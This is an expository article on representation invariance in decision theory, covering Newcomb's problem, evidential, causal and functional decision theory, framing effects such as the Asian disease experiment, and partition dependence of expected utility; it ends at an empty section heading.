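# Representation invariance in decision procedures and agent designs

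## World models, encodings and what invariance means

Representation invariance is the condition that an agent makes the same choice under equivalent ways of writing down its model of the world. An agent that thinks ahead uses such a model to work out what would follow from each possible action. Whoever writes the model down has to choose names, a list of possibilities and perhaps program code, and could nearly always have chosen others. The subject belongs mostly to decision theory, the field between philosophy, economics and mathematics that studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It also arises in computer science whenever a program picks from options that arrive in some order or data format.

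### One decision problem written three ways

An agent must choose between two options, o1 and o2, and has no idea which of two states the world is in, S1 or S2. Option o1 is worth 8 to the agent in S1 and 2 in S2. Option o2 is worth 1 in S1 and 7 in S2. The numbers come from Gustafsson (2022), *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*.

One could write the same problem in other ways. One could swap the two options' names, so that the option worth 8 in S1 is called "o2". One could split S2 into two states, S2 on even-numbered days of the month and S2 on odd-numbered days, with the same payoffs in both. One could also write different programs to hold the payoffs. One program might store the four numbers in a table, while another sets s = 0 for S1 and s = 1 for S2, then computes 8 − 6s for o1 and 1 + 6s for o2. Both programs return the same number for every input.

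Most people would say that the choice should not differ from one version to the next, at least when only the names change, although experiments on framing show that people's own choices often shift with the wording. The choices made by simple decision rules can shift too. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet, so swapping the names makes it pick the other option. The Laplace rule, a classic method for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, gives every state the same probability and takes the option with the highest average payoff. With two states, o1 averages (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and o2 averages (1 + 7)/2 = 4. After the split there are three states, so o1 averages (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and o2 averages (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, which reverses the ranking.

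A procedure that runs the program and uses only the returned numbers cannot distinguish the two versions. But if a procedure reads the stored table from the top and stops at the first payoff above 6, its choice depends on the order of the rows. It finds the 8 and takes o1, but if the programmer had stored the row for o2 first, it would have found the 7 and taken o2.

### Terms

A world model is whatever an agent uses to work out what would follow from each action or policy available to it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might meet. The term "world model" is deliberately loose, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow it to cover beliefs and intuitions in someone's head, a full probability distribution, or a neural network that approximates one. An encoding is a way of writing down a world model or decision problem, and a re-encoding replaces one encoding with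 another that counts as equivalent.

A procedure is extensional if its choice depends only on the model's input-output behavior, meaning what the model yields for each action. It is intensional (not "intentional") if its choice also depends on how the model is written or described. Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, define extensionality precisely for a shopper who clicks through search results. The shopper faces a structured object, such as the list [x, x, y]. Removing order and repetition leaves the set {x, y}, which they call the extension of the list. Two lists a and b are equivalent, written a ~ b, if they have the same extension, and a procedure P is extensional if a ~ b always implies P(a) = P(b).

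A shopper who takes the first item above some threshold of quality fails this test. Suppose y and z clear the threshold and x does not. The shopper takes y from [x, y, z] but z from [x, z, y]. Oliva and Zahn reserve "intensional" for the opposite extreme, a procedure that depends only on the arrangement, such as always taking the first item on the list. By their definition, the threshold shopper is neither extensional nor intensional. In the wider usage, any dependence on the arrangement makes a procedure intensional.

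### The requirement

Write D(M) for what a decision procedure D chooses when it receives the encoding M, and M ~ M′ for "M and M′ are equivalent". Then D is representation invariant with respect to ~ if

M ~ M′ implies D(M′) = D(M),

or, where the re-encoding renames the actions by a one-to-one translation t,

M ~ M′ implies D(M′) = t(D(M)).

Suppose the two options tie, each worth 5 in every state. Swapping their names leaves the encoding unchanged, so the second line requires an option that the swap also leaves unchanged, and there is none. An invariant procedure must therefore return both options as a set or randomize between them. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, takes the first approach and lets a decision criterion return any non-empty subset of the options.

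Invariance is also easier to achieve than it looks. Oliva and Zahn prove that a procedure is extensional exactly when it behaves like a function from sets to choices. The proof picks a standard encoding for each set. Replacing a list with the standard encoding of its set doesn't change an extensional procedure's choice, so the choice depends only on the set. Similarly, any procedure can be made extensional by putting each list into a standard order before running it. This removes one kind of arbitrariness but doesn't ensure a good choice. A shopper who sorts hard drives by serial number and buys the first one is extensional, but will sometimes buy a bad drive.

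The invariance requirement has no content until we specify the equivalence relation ~. If only identical encodings are equivalent, every procedure that always gives the same answer to the same input satisfies the requirement. Only a procedure that ignores its model satisfies it if all encodings with the same list of options are equivalent. The disputes are about relations between these extremes, and the main decision theories already disagree about them because they use different information from a world model.

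### Expected utility and three theories of choice

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Computing it requires a partition, which is a set of states of which exactly one must hold. The formula is EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) · U(a, s), where the sum runs over the states s and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s. It uses P(s if a) rather than P(s) because the probability of a state can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes the probability of passing.

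Theories of choice disagree about how to read that "if", and the standard case for telling them apart is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

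| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the world is expected to be given that the act is done. In EDT, P(s if a) is the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a). If the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility equals dollars, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

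Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. The boxes are already full or empty, so the choice does not affect the probability p that the million is there. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Some formulations of the theory use the probability of a conditional such as "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead build the causal facts into the states, so that ordinary probabilities suffice. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

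Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision algorithm produced that act wherever it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators both working out 6288 + 1048. If the predictor made its forecast by modeling the agent's reasoning, a different output of that reasoning would have meant a different forecast. FDT therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as EDT does, and one-boxes. But an algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so FDT has to evaluate counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and wonders why they don't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which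 could be true. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out which facts depend on an algorithm's output is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

EDT, CDT and FDT need different inputs, so a difference between two world models that is only notational under one theory can determine the choice under another. EDT takes a probability distribution P. CDT takes P and a causal graph G. FDT also takes a distribution and a graph, but the graph must have a node for the output of the decision algorithm and arrows for logical as well as causal dependence. Two models with the same P but different causal graphs are therefore equivalent under EDT, but CDT can recommend different actions in them.

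### Candidate equivalence relations

The table lists the main candidate equivalence relations, roughly from the weakest invariance requirement to the strongest. A coarser relation counts more encodings as equivalent, so it places a stronger requirement on the procedure.

| Equivalence relation | What a re-encoding may change | A procedure whose choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Labels and order of actions and states | The alphabetical rule |
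| Splitting or duplicating states | How many states share the same payoffs | The Laplace rule |
| Logical equivalence | The wording of any statement, so long as its truth conditions stay the same | An agent that has not yet done the sum, and doubts that "6288 + 1048" and "7336" name the same prize |
| Same causal structure | Everything apart from the probabilities and the causal arrows | FDT |
| Same probability distribution | The causal arrows as well | CDT |
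| Same function computed by a program | All of the code | The search that stops at the first good payoff |

Only at the start of this list does each relation imply the next. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats a decision problem as a matrix with the agent's acts as rows, states of the environment as columns and outcomes as entries. Two matrices are isomorphic if the rows of one can be matched one to one with the rows of the other, and likewise the columns, so that the entries agree. They are biextensionally equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them isomorphic. Identical matrices are isomorphic, and isomorphic matrices are biextensionally equivalent, but neither converse holds. Gustafsson's two-state and three-state problems are biextensionally equivalent but not isomorphic, and the Laplace rule treats them differently.

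The probabilities cause the problem there. If the agent had given S2 a probability of one half and divided that between the two halves of S2, o1 would still have scored 8/2 + 2/4 + 2/4 = 5. Splitting a state does harm when a procedure bases its probabilities on the number of states. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends well beyond Laplace's rule, and proves that no rule for choosing in ignorance can be unaffected by such splits and also satisfy four other conditions that look hard to give up.

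Whether two models with the same joint distribution count as equivalent depends on the decision theory. If Newcomb's predictor is replaced by a machine that fills the opaque box after the choice, and responds to it correctly 99% of the time, the joint probabilities of act and contents can stay the same. EDT then treats the two problems alike, but CDT switches to one-boxing because the act now causes the contents. Advocates of CDT will therefore reject "same distribution" as a standard of equivalence.

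In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking for the same reason it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is that the act cannot change the background fact, so the agent should take the sure gain. FDT treats the two problems differently. It recommends smoking but also one-boxing, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. The last row depends on the program's inputs and outputs. If the program takes an act and returns probabilities of outcomes, someone has already decided whether those are EDT's, CDT's or FDT's probabilities.

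Arrangement can carry information, too. Oliva and Zahn point out that an online shop usually sorts its results, such as by price or capacity. A shopper who cares only about capacity, and knows that the list runs from largest to smallest, should take the first item without reading further. Shuffling the list would remove the information the shopper was using. Even which columns are duplicates depends on how finely one describes outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a model that records whether Amy has a sandwich for lunch but ignores the color of her socks. Two states that differ only in sock color are duplicates in that model, but not in one that also records sock color.

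### Choices, utility numbers and environments that react to code

Invariance of the choice neither implies nor follows from invariance of the utility numbers, though the two are easy to confuse. Multiplying every payoff in the first example by 10 and adding 3 changes the Laplace averages from 5 and 4 to 53 and 43, but the choice stays the same. Maskin lists it as a standard condition on a decision criterion that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant must not affect which decisions are optimal. He credits the condition to the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of such criteria. Conversely, if two options tie and the procedure breaks ties alphabetically, renaming them can change the choice without changing any utility numbers.

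Representation invariance concerns what an agent does with different encodings of its model. Whether the environment reacts to the agent's code or only to its behavior is a fact about the world, which the model should include and every equivalent encoding has to preserve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards exactly those agents who follow the alphabetical rule. An agent that knew this and could rewrite itself in time would have a good reason to adopt the rule, and doing so for that reason would not violate any invariance principle.

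"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" informally calls a problem "fair" when the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand. It counts Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares which boxes the agent takes, not how the agent came to take them. The original version of the puzzle fits this definition slightly less well, because a footnote adds that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by a random device.

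An environment that depends on an agent's behavior can cause problems even when nothing reads the agent's code. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, researchers usually assume that the environment stays the same whatever policy the learner adopts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on environments that break this assumption, as Newcomb's predictor does. In such environments, learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, roughly those that still look best to an agent who expects to follow them, so they may never settle on the optimal policy.

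The line between code and behavior is hard to draw. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on the action, yet the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. They regard the game as unfair to the FDT agent and would like to compare its score with that of a CDT agent playing against a copy of itself. But they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

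## The principle that equivalent descriptions deserve the same choice

The most familiar kind of re-encoding changes the wording of a decision problem but not the facts. Economists long assumed that a rational person would make the same choice under either wording, but seldom stated the assumption. The economist Kenneth Arrow stated it in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), an address on psychologists' findings about choice under risk. He borrowed the logicians' term "extensionality" for the requirement that a choice depend on the set of available options, regardless of how that set is described.

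Arrow's example is a shopper's budget. To put numbers to it, suppose she has $100, bread costs $2 and wine costs $10. She can afford any b loaves and w bottles for which 2b + 10w ≤ 100. If her income and both prices double, the condition becomes 4b + 20w ≤ 200, and the same baskets satisfy it. Economists conclude that she will buy the same basket as before. Arrow points out that this last step is an axiom. The arithmetic shows only that the two conditions describe the same set of baskets.

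In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this requirement invariance and list it with three other principles behind expected utility theory. Cancellation lets an agent ignore any state in which all the options have the same outcome, and many theorists reject it. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) is open to question. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in some state and at least as good in all the others, seems essential to them. They report that everyone accepts invariance. They count two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, see that they describe the same problem, and they require the same choice even from someone who has not reflected.

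The principle rarely appears among a theory's axioms because the way theorists define an option usually builds it in. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic example, defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. Under this definition, "win $10 if a coin lands heads" and "receive $10, but hand it back if the coin lands tails" are the same act, since both give $10 on heads and nothing on tails. More generally, if f(s) = g(s) in every state s, then f and g are the same function, and a ranking of functions cannot place a function above itself. The theory needs no axiom against ranking the two descriptions differently, because it cannot express the difference between them. But before the theory applies, someone has to choose a set of states and translate the real options into functions on it.

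### One epidemic described twice

The best-known evidence that people violate invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine the United States preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs and were told to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read about the consequences in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

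| Version | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both rows describe the same sure program and the same gamble. Yet support for the sure program fell by 50 percentage points. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment compares groups and does not show any individual reversing their choice. But chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large between groups of this size.

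Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. A square-root curve illustrates this if we leave aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities. If the reference point is 600 deaths, saving 200 people has a value of √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of √600/3 ≈ 8.2, so people prefer the sure program. If the reference point is no deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

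Experts also seem to be swayed by how a choice is described. Arrow describes a study, unpublished at the time, in which physicians and others chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. When the data were presented this way, as survival rates, 84% of the physicians preferred surgery, compared with 50% when the same data were presented as death rates.

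In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman name two mechanisms that would make a person's choices invariant. One is to translate every problem into a standard form before evaluating it, as Oliva and Zahn's proof does. The eye does something like this when a white plate seen from an angle in dim light still looks round and white. The other is to value money and lives in strict proportion to their amount and weight them by their probabilities, so that the choice of reference point makes no difference. Because people do neither reliably, Tversky and Kahneman call invariance "normatively indispensable" but false as a description of behavior, and they give up hope of a single theory that both prescribes and describes choice.

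### Choosing from a set together with a frame

A theory that defines options as functions or sets cannot express what the students did. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) provides notation that can. It represents a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a frame, which is something the chooser can observe that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but may still affect the choice. A choice function c picks one member c(A, f) of A for every such pair. Invariance is the condition that c(A, f) = c(A, g) for every set A and every two frames f and g.

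One of their examples is a consumer influenced by advertising. The frame gives the number of advertisements i(x) for each product x, and the consumer buys the product with the highest i(x) · u(x), where u(x) is a fixed weight. Suppose u is 3 for product a and 2 for product b. With one advertisement each, the scores are 3 and 2, so the consumer buys a. A second advertisement for b raises its score to 4, so the consumer buys b instead, although neither product has changed.

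Suppose an economist sees what the consumer buys but not the advertisements. The economist can then list only which products the consumer buys from A under at least one frame. Since enough advertising can sell any product with a positive weight, the list contains everything in A, and the economist learns nothing from it about how the consumer chooses. In other cases, the economist could mistake dependence on wording for ordinary indecision. Salant and Rubinstein consider agents for whom each frame triggers its own ranking of the options, as "saved" might trigger a ranking with the sure program on top. They prove that, given one further condition on how choices from different sets fit together, such an agent's list is exactly what an agent with a single, possibly incomplete ranking would produce.

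The formalism does not determine which pieces of information are frames. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man from the set A for a woman f. One could write this as (A, f), but the best choice depends on f, because a match with one woman is a different outcome from a match with another. They exclude such cases by assumption.

### Why redescription should leave a choice alone

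Put as explicitly as possible, the argument for invariance runs:

1. What an option is worth to an agent depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. Redescribing an option changes neither its outcomes nor their probabilities.
3. A rational agent chooses according to what the options are worth.

So redescribing the options should not change a rational agent's choice. The argument is valid if the agent treats ties consistently, and its premises seem obviously true at first.

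Another argument is that agents who break the rule can be led to lose money. Tversky and Kahneman mention the "money pump", the usual argument for transitivity, in which someone with circular preferences pays for a series of exchanges that ends where it began. A similar pump can be built for preferences that depend on wording. Suppose an investor with $600 at stake can choose between a plan that leaves him $200 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of keeping all $600 and a two-thirds chance of keeping nothing. He prefers the plan when the options are described as money kept and the gamble when they are described as money lost, and he will pay $1 to exchange the option he likes less for the other. He starts with the gamble. A trader describes both options as money kept and sells him the plan for the gamble plus $1. The trader then describes both as money lost and sells the gamble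 back for the plan plus $1. The investor again holds the gamble but has $2 less.

The pump works only if the investor judges each offer in the trader's words. If he restates every offer as money kept before deciding, he loses at most one dollar, but he then already satisfies invariance. Most victims would presumably fail to notice that they are buying back what they have just sold, but an investor who sees the equivalence and still acts on whichever description he heard last will also pay both dollars. He can protect himself by looking ahead and refusing the first trade, even if he still finds the plan more attractive under one description than under the other. So the argument counts against acting on each description as it comes, but it doesn't show that the two evaluations are themselves irrational. It also has little bearing on an agent that cannot work out the equivalence.

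People can also lose money without any trader. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. A version with real payoffs produced much the same mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman did the addition for another 86 people, all of them picked the better combination, so the failure here clearly depends on not seeing the equivalence.

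Such losses may not drive out the people who make them. Arrow doubts the standard reply that rational traders will end up with all the wealth. Suppose a company spends heavily on research, and other investors look only at its current profits. A rational investor knows that the shares are worth more than their price, but can collect the difference only by tying up money until the research pays off. Tversky and Kahneman cite racetrack betting, where gamblers so underestimate a favorite's chance of finishing second or third that a profitable strategy remains, despite high stakes and expert competition.

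### When the wording is evidence

People usually learn about their options from someone who chose how to describe them. A doctor who says that 20% of patients die and a doctor who says that 80% survive have stated the same fact, but a patient might reasonably wonder why each chose that wording. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Logically equivalent frames are often not information equivalent.

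*Framing Effects and Rationality*, a later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, describes several experiments. In one, people rolled a weighted die six times and reported the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had one with five black and one white. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported that black came up three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever turned up more often than they had reason to expect.

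A listener can use the speaker's choice of description to infer background facts. Let C be the hypothesis that the die has only one black side, and suppose the listener initially gives C a probability of 50%. By Bayes' rule, if the speaker reports the result in terms of black, the probability of C rises to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker reports it in terms of white, the probability falls to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. In general, if speakers use description "A" more often when C holds than when it doesn't, then "A" is evidence for C and the alternative description is evidence against it.

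Listeners seem to pick up on such cues. Sher and McKenzie asked people to pour water from a full glass into an empty one, then asked them for either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. People handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. In another experiment, people were much more likely to describe a research team by its success rate after reading about a brilliant team than after reading about a hopeless one with the same rate.

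On this account, a patient who doesn't know the normal death rate has some reason to prefer the treatment with "80% survival", because a doctor tends to mention deaths when there are more of them than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations of why people rate ground beef higher when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The traditional one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. The other is that "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean, which a shopper should take into account.

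If this is right, redescription can change the probabilities, and the second premise of the argument is false as stated. If d is the event that the speaker used a particular description, the listener should rank acts by Σ P(s | d) · U(a, s), and a different d can justify a different ranking. Sher and McKenzie therefore replace the old principle with one that requires the same choice only under information-equivalent descriptions. In the terms used here, two world models that record different remarks by the doctor are not encodings of the same model. If a coin toss picks the wording and the listener knows it, the wording provides no evidence and the original principle applies again.

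It is uncertain how much of the disease result this explains. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the sure program described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So hearing "saved" is some evidence that the speaker favors the sure program. But these speakers mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the original problem used only one of the two throughout. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether important information leaks in such problems. The original instructions also made the figures exact, so students could infer little beyond somebody's opinion, and it is unclear how much weight they should have given it.

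The psychologist David Mandel offers a different explanation, described on Data Colada, a blog about behavioral research. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". The sure program then saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so it is reasonable to like it better in the first. Mandel predicted that writing "exactly 200" would remove the effect, though researchers dispute whether it does. In another experiment, about people at risk in a war zone instead of an epidemic, he asked participants how they had understood the numbers, and found a framing effect only among those who took them as minimums. If he is right about the students, the principle still stands and its most famous violation was not a violation, because "at least 200 saved" and "at least 400 dead" describe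 different prospects. That would leave the pair of money bets, which neither Mandel's reading nor a speaker's hints easily explains.

### Knowing that the descriptions match and still preferring one

So far everyone agrees that a person who knows two options to be identical, and learns nothing from the wording, should value them equally. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies this in *Frame It Again* (2020). He argues that a rational person can have preferences of the form

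F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o),

where ≻ means "is preferred to", and F₁(o) and F₂(o) are two ways of framing one outcome o, which the person knows to be one outcome. He calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If the objects of preference were bare outcomes, o would be both better and worse than A. Bermúdez says that people always prefer outcomes under some framing, so there is no circle.

Bermúdez's leading example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play. The goddess Artemis is keeping his fleet from sailing to Troy, and a prophet tells him that only sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia will bring back the wind. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks this reflects well on Agamemnon's reasoning, because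 some reasons become visible only under a particular framing, and a person who tries to do justice to a terrible situation will look at it in more than one way. He is attacking the premise that an option's worth depends only on outcomes and probabilities.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Likewise, Agamemnon can in general prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter and still conclude that, all things considered, he should sacrifice her in this case. That conclusion is about the whole act, whichever way it is described.

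This seems the more natural reading of the play, and it avoids an awkward consequence of Bermúdez's view. Agamemnon has to act, and he cannot follow Artemis's will without killing Iphigenia. If he ranks the deed above the alternative under one description and below it under another, his ranking gives him no guidance until he decides which description to act on, and he would need further reasons for that decision.

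Bermúdez also applies the idea to temptation. A person who would rather have a small reward now than a larger one later may hold out by thinking of the later reward as "having successfully resisted". Lau replies that if resisting temptation has value, that value was part of the outcome all along, and the person underestimated the outcome at first. But Lau does accept that some framing effects are rational. There is evidence that people who see intelligence as something they can develop are more likely to succeed, so a project may be worth starting only for someone who adopts that attitude. Lau treats the object of choice as the project together with the attitude. The project with the attitude and the project without it are then different options, and valuing them differently is consistent with extensionality.

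*Framing it right?* (Mamou, 2024) and a separate paper on the same dispute address what a correct representation of a decision would be. In the first, Mamou defends extensionality against Bermúdez and the philosopher Frederic Schick, who argued in 1992 that people choose partly according to how they understand their options. Mamou offers another model of inner conflict, in which one action has several consequences that the person cannot weigh against each other. On this model, Agamemnon faces a single act that obeys a goddess and kills a child, and his trouble is that he has no common scale for the two. This preserves Bermúdez's convincing point that Agamemnon has real reasons on both sides, without making the value of the act depend on how it is described.

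The thesis is less favorable to the traditional principle. Mamou argues that limited agents always leave most facts out when they represent a decision, and that they should select facts in whatever way serves the ends they care about. On this view, a framing effect is bad when it makes an agent choose inconsistently between situations that are "evaluatively equivalent", meaning roughly that they do not differ in any way that matters to the agent. Extensionality is therefore the wrong test for a bad framing effect.

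### Which differences make a different outcome

One difficulty with Lau's treatment of attitudes is that if an attitude may be added to the description of an option, anything else could be too. Any agent that violates invariance chooses x from {x, y} under some frame f and y under another frame g. If the options are relabeled to include their frames, the agent chooses (x, f) from {(x, f), (y, f)} and (y, g) from {(x, g), (y, g)}. These sets have no members in common, and invariance only restricts choices from the same set, so the agent no longer violates it. The same relabeling would make every student's choices in the disease experiment consistent with invariance.

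John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) raised this problem for principles of consistency in general. Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would then be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a circle. Maurice can answer that staying home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, which removes the circle. His answer may be a good one, but if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, nobody's preferences can be inconsistent.

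Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the word "saved" would not be if it carries no information and the same people live and die. The rule gives the principle some force again, but one can't use the principle to show that an agent is irrational without first judging which preferences are rational. Many economists and philosophers had hoped to avoid that judgment by relying on consistency requirements.

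Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own cases depend on such a judgment. Jullien's *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical* uses psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between strict framing, where two problems redescribe exactly the same situation, and loose framing, where they are equivalent only from the standpoint of economic theory. The disease problem is an example of strict framing. In an example of loose framing, people first receive €1,000 and then choose between another €500 for certain and a 50% chance of another €1,000. In the second version, they first receive €2,000 and then choose between losing €500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing €1,000. In both versions, the safe choice leaves them €1,500 richer, and the risky one leaves them either €1,000 or €2,000 richer. Prospect theory predicts the safe choice in the first version and the risky one in the second. The two versions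 are the same problem only by the convention that final wealth is what matters. Someone who minds losing money that is already theirs could say that the second version contains an outcome the first does not.

One could let the agent decide which differences matter. Tversky and Kahneman do this when they appeal to what the decision maker would recognize on reflection, as does Mamou with differences that the agent cares about. This avoids imposing a list of acceptable preferences, but it also makes the requirement easy to satisfy for anyone with unusual concerns. If a student saw the two epidemic programs side by side and still insisted that saving 200 of the 600 is better than letting 400 die, the student would satisfy invariance by that standard. Under Broome's rule, the student would still have to say what makes it better.

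## Dividing the possibilities into states

Broome's rule is about outcomes, which are the entries in a decision table. The table's columns are states, and whoever draws it up must decide how to divide the possibilities into them. An act's expected utility is partition invariant if it is the same under every such division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a vital property. Without it, different acts can rank best in different accurate tables of the same problem, so ranking best in one table doesn't show that an act is the right choice. The Laplace rule has a related fault because it gets its probabilities by counting states, but expected utility can depend on the partition even when the agent has a definite probability for everything.

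### Two sets of columns for Newcomb's problem

One can divide the possibilities in Newcomb's problem by what the predictor predicted (the prediction partition) or by whether the prediction is right (the accuracy partition).

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
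| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The same four amounts appear under both partitions, but the two in the bottom row swap places. If an agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, the predictor expected two-boxing and was right. Under the prediction partition, two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column, so it dominates. Under the accuracy partition, it is $999,000 worse if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 better if the prediction is wrong, so neither act dominates.

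The simplest expected utility formula gives each state a single probability, whatever the act:

U(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s).

Under the prediction partition, two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the probabilities, as in CDT's calculation. Under the accuracy partition, if the prediction has a 0.99 chance of being right, one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The recommendation changes from two-boxing to one-boxing, although the boxes, the predictor and the agent's beliefs are the same.

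The formula requires each state to have the same probability whichever act the agent chooses, and here the two partitions cannot both meet that requirement. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers, "predicted one-boxing" has a probability of 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. These probabilities are equal only if the predictor is right half the time, and then the conflict disappears because two-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both partitions. It yields $501,000 against $500,000 under the accuracy partition, and the usual $1,000 more than one-boxing under the other.

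### Nozick on when to trust dominance

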